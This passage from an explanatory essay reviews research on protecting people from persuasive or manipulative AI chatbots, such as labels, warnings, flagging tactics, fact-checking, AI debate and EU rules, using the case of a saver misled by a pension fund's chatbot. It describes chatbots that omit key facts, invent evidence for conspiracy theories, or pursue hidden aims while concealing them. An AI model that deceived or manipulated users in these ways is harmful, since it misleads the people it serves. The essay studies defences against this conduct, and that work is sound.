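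An accuracy rule doesn't eliminate those seven or eight points, because the model could still pick out suspicious facts and leave out their context. Ruth's chatbot could mislead her in the same way without trying to. The instruction might remove most of the six or so false claims among her thirty, but the chatbot still wouldn't mention her employer's contributions, since an omission isn't an inaccurate claim. An instruction to include the strongest points on the other side would help her more, but Costello and colleagues didn't test one.

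An instruction also protects people only if whoever writes the instructions includes it, and the private fund writes its own. A limit that the developer builds into the model is harder to remove. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had permission to invent evidence, but it promoted the theory in only about 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%, and under 4% of its claims were false. The other three models mostly did as they were told, so a more capable model won't necessarily behave like GPT-5.2.

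GPT-5.2 had an easy task, though, because about nine in ten of the theories were false. Moving a pension is good for some savers and bad for others. A model that refused to argue for any transfer would be useless to savers who should move, and to argue only for the right transfers, it would need to know the rules of each saver's scheme.

Developers could also limit how much a chatbot writes. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, holding an AI system to human speed and message length cut its effect by 4.2 points. With twelve claims to check instead of thirty, Ruth would need an hour instead of two and a half. But the limit would presumably weaken good advice too.

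### Correcting people afterwards

After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. Participants then talked with a fresh AI model that rebutted the false claims, using the full transcript and the first model's instructions. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below that level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 ended at 10.

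So people give up what a chatbot has just taught them when they are corrected, but the conditions for correction were nearly ideal. The researchers knew who had heard what and stepped in within minutes. They also told people that the AI had probably misled them, which may have lowered belief even without a rebuttal. Nobody would be watching Ruth's chat, and a correction a month later would change her mind only after she had signed the form.

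### Labels and warnings

Labels are the easiest way to help listeners, and the law already requires some. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make almost no difference to how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

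*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. The label gave them no new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI.

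A third group saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions underneath, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They saw all the instructions together, so it is unclear which part mattered.

A much vaguer warning did about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some people a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade or to present one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in political opinions by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Measured in points, the pooled reduction was about two. Adding which side the AI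 would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

It is sensible for listeners to discount a one-sided case, but warning them about one may work less well outside politics. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how much it persuaded them.

Warnings could also do harm. Suppose 100 savers would otherwise follow a chatbot's advice, which is right for 80 of them. If a warning makes half of them ignore it, ten avoid a mistake and forty miss out on good advice. A useful warning should make people doubt bad advice more than good advice, and Orchinik and Rand leave to later research whether warnings do this. Their warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging.

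*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. Some of its 274 participants did a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, choosing the next word and picking the answers that a reward model would prefer. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, begged for money for no particular reason, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, and the share of people persuaded was lower in all three situations, including the harmless ones. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the begging chatbot. That might be a sign of better judgement, but each situation had only about 46 people from each group, and many of them paid nothing.

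### Flagging tactics during the chat

A general warning leaves listeners to work out which parts of a reply to distrust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that points out those parts. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, the window tagged suspect replies. People could open a tag to see the suspect wording, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The beliefs of people in this group moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 15.3 points for people with an ordinary chat window.

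This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the flags depended on the AI's own plans. The researchers had it choose a tactic before each reply, and the window displayed that choice. When they asked another AI model to identify tactics from the text alone, its judgements hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A company that wanted to manipulate people would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans. The private fund had no plans to share, because its software kept whatever replies worked without planning a tactic.

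Flags may also put people off good advice. Every participant talked with a manipulative AI, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the window wrongly flags an honest one. And there would be no phrase to highlight in Ruth's chat, because the problem is a missing fact.

### Citations and AI fact-checkers

People seldom use citations to check an AI system's claims, even though citations would save them the trouble of searching for each one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT questions and received answers with no links, one link or five. They trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random and had nothing to do with the question, though relevant links increased trust more. They checked a link on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

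In a study of 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that invalid reference links raised trust in AI search answers as much as valid ones, so most people seem to respond to the presence of a citation whether or not it is valid. Highlighting how confident the AI was lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low, so it didn't help people tell which answers to trust either.

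If Ruth won't check the links herself, she might ask the chatbot whether it is sure. But the consultants who challenged GPT-4 mostly got a more forceful defence of its first answer. According to Walsh, the researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the first one's output.

Checking claims with a second AI system works only as well as that system does. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot with web search about each headline, and then rated it again. The chatbots leaned left or right but labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly.

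| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

With true headlines, a wrong verdict shifted people's trust in the headline about as much as a right one. When the chatbot called a false headline true, people resisted more but still trusted the headline more than before. The chatbots were right often enough to do more good than harm overall, but an older system was not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT 3.5 caught 90% of false headlines but was unsure about 65% of true ones and called another 20% false. Its help didn't necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

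### Two AI systems on opposite sides

A fact-checker examines what the first chatbot wrote and may not notice what it left out. An opponent has more reason to look for omissions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If a second chatbot had to argue that Ruth should stay in her scheme, the loss of £1,600 a year would be one of its best arguments. Ruth couldn't have thought to raise this herself, but she could easily see why it mattered once someone else did.

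*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of debate, which had mixed results. Short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate when the judges couldn't read all of it. In Khan and colleagues (2024), debates between strong AI models about a text that the judges couldn't see did make weaker judges more accurate. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy further. The opposite tends to happen with a single persuader, presumably because there is no skilled opponent to answer.

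Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in such experiments with human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which is close to Ruth's situation.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and a single adviser on 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, the share went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was under 5 points, which could be chance.

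The single adviser looks bad partly because it was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that assigning an AI an answer it wouldn't endorse can make this comparison artificially weak. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. Judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would judge correctly about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%), the same as with debate. With a more reliable adviser than that, they would do better without debate. So debate is most valuable to listeners who don't know how reliable their adviser is.

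Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The groups started at different levels, so part of the contrast could be luck, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first added nothing. AI judges often did no better with debates and sometimes did worse, which counts against leaving the judging to another AI.

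These questions all had known answers. A debate could help Ruth discover that she might lose her employer's contributions, but not which fund will grow faster over the next twenty years. Both debaters could also miss the same fact if neither had her scheme's rules. And the fund has no reason to provide an opponent, so she would have to find one herself.

### What the rules require

Many of the more effective aids depend on something that only a chatbot's operator can supply, such as its real instructions. Article 50 labels don't reveal those instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a binding, auditable duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose, similar to the EU's rules on political advertising. Ruth would learn a lot from a notice that the private fund ran the chatbot and had kept the replies after which the most savers signed.

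Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than disclosure and bans some AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

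Ruth lives in England, outside the EU, but suppose she managed a garden centre in Ireland, where the ban applies. The fund's chatbot led her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and £1,600 a year for twenty years is £32,000 before any growth. Her case is still hard to decide because of the word "purposefully" in the ban. Someone at the fund decided to keep whatever replies got signatures, though nobody there decided to hide the contributions. A regulator who thought like Noggle would look for a person who meant to mislead her, while one who thought like Klenk would find the selection process enough. The ordinary chatbot almost certainly falls outside the ban, because it used no such technique.

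Two leading developers have set broader standards for their own models. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to steer users by hiding relevant facts or by selective emphasis. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic said it wants its Claude models to avoid creating false impressions, even with technically true statements, and to volunteer information that a user would probably want. Businesses can restrict what Claude discusses, but they may not turn it against their own users' basic interests.

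These standards are aims, and a model may not meet them. They also apply only to what the model writes, and the fund's software hid the contributions by choosing among replies the model had already written. Even if every reply had been an honest attempt to help, savers would have seen only the ones that didn't mention the contributions. To prevent that, a developer would have to control what its customers do with the output, and the fund could avoid those controls by using a model that anyone can download and run.

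The standards suit the ordinary chatbot better. A model that volunteered what Ruth would want to know should have told her to ask about her employer's contributions before she signed, even if it didn't have her scheme's rules.
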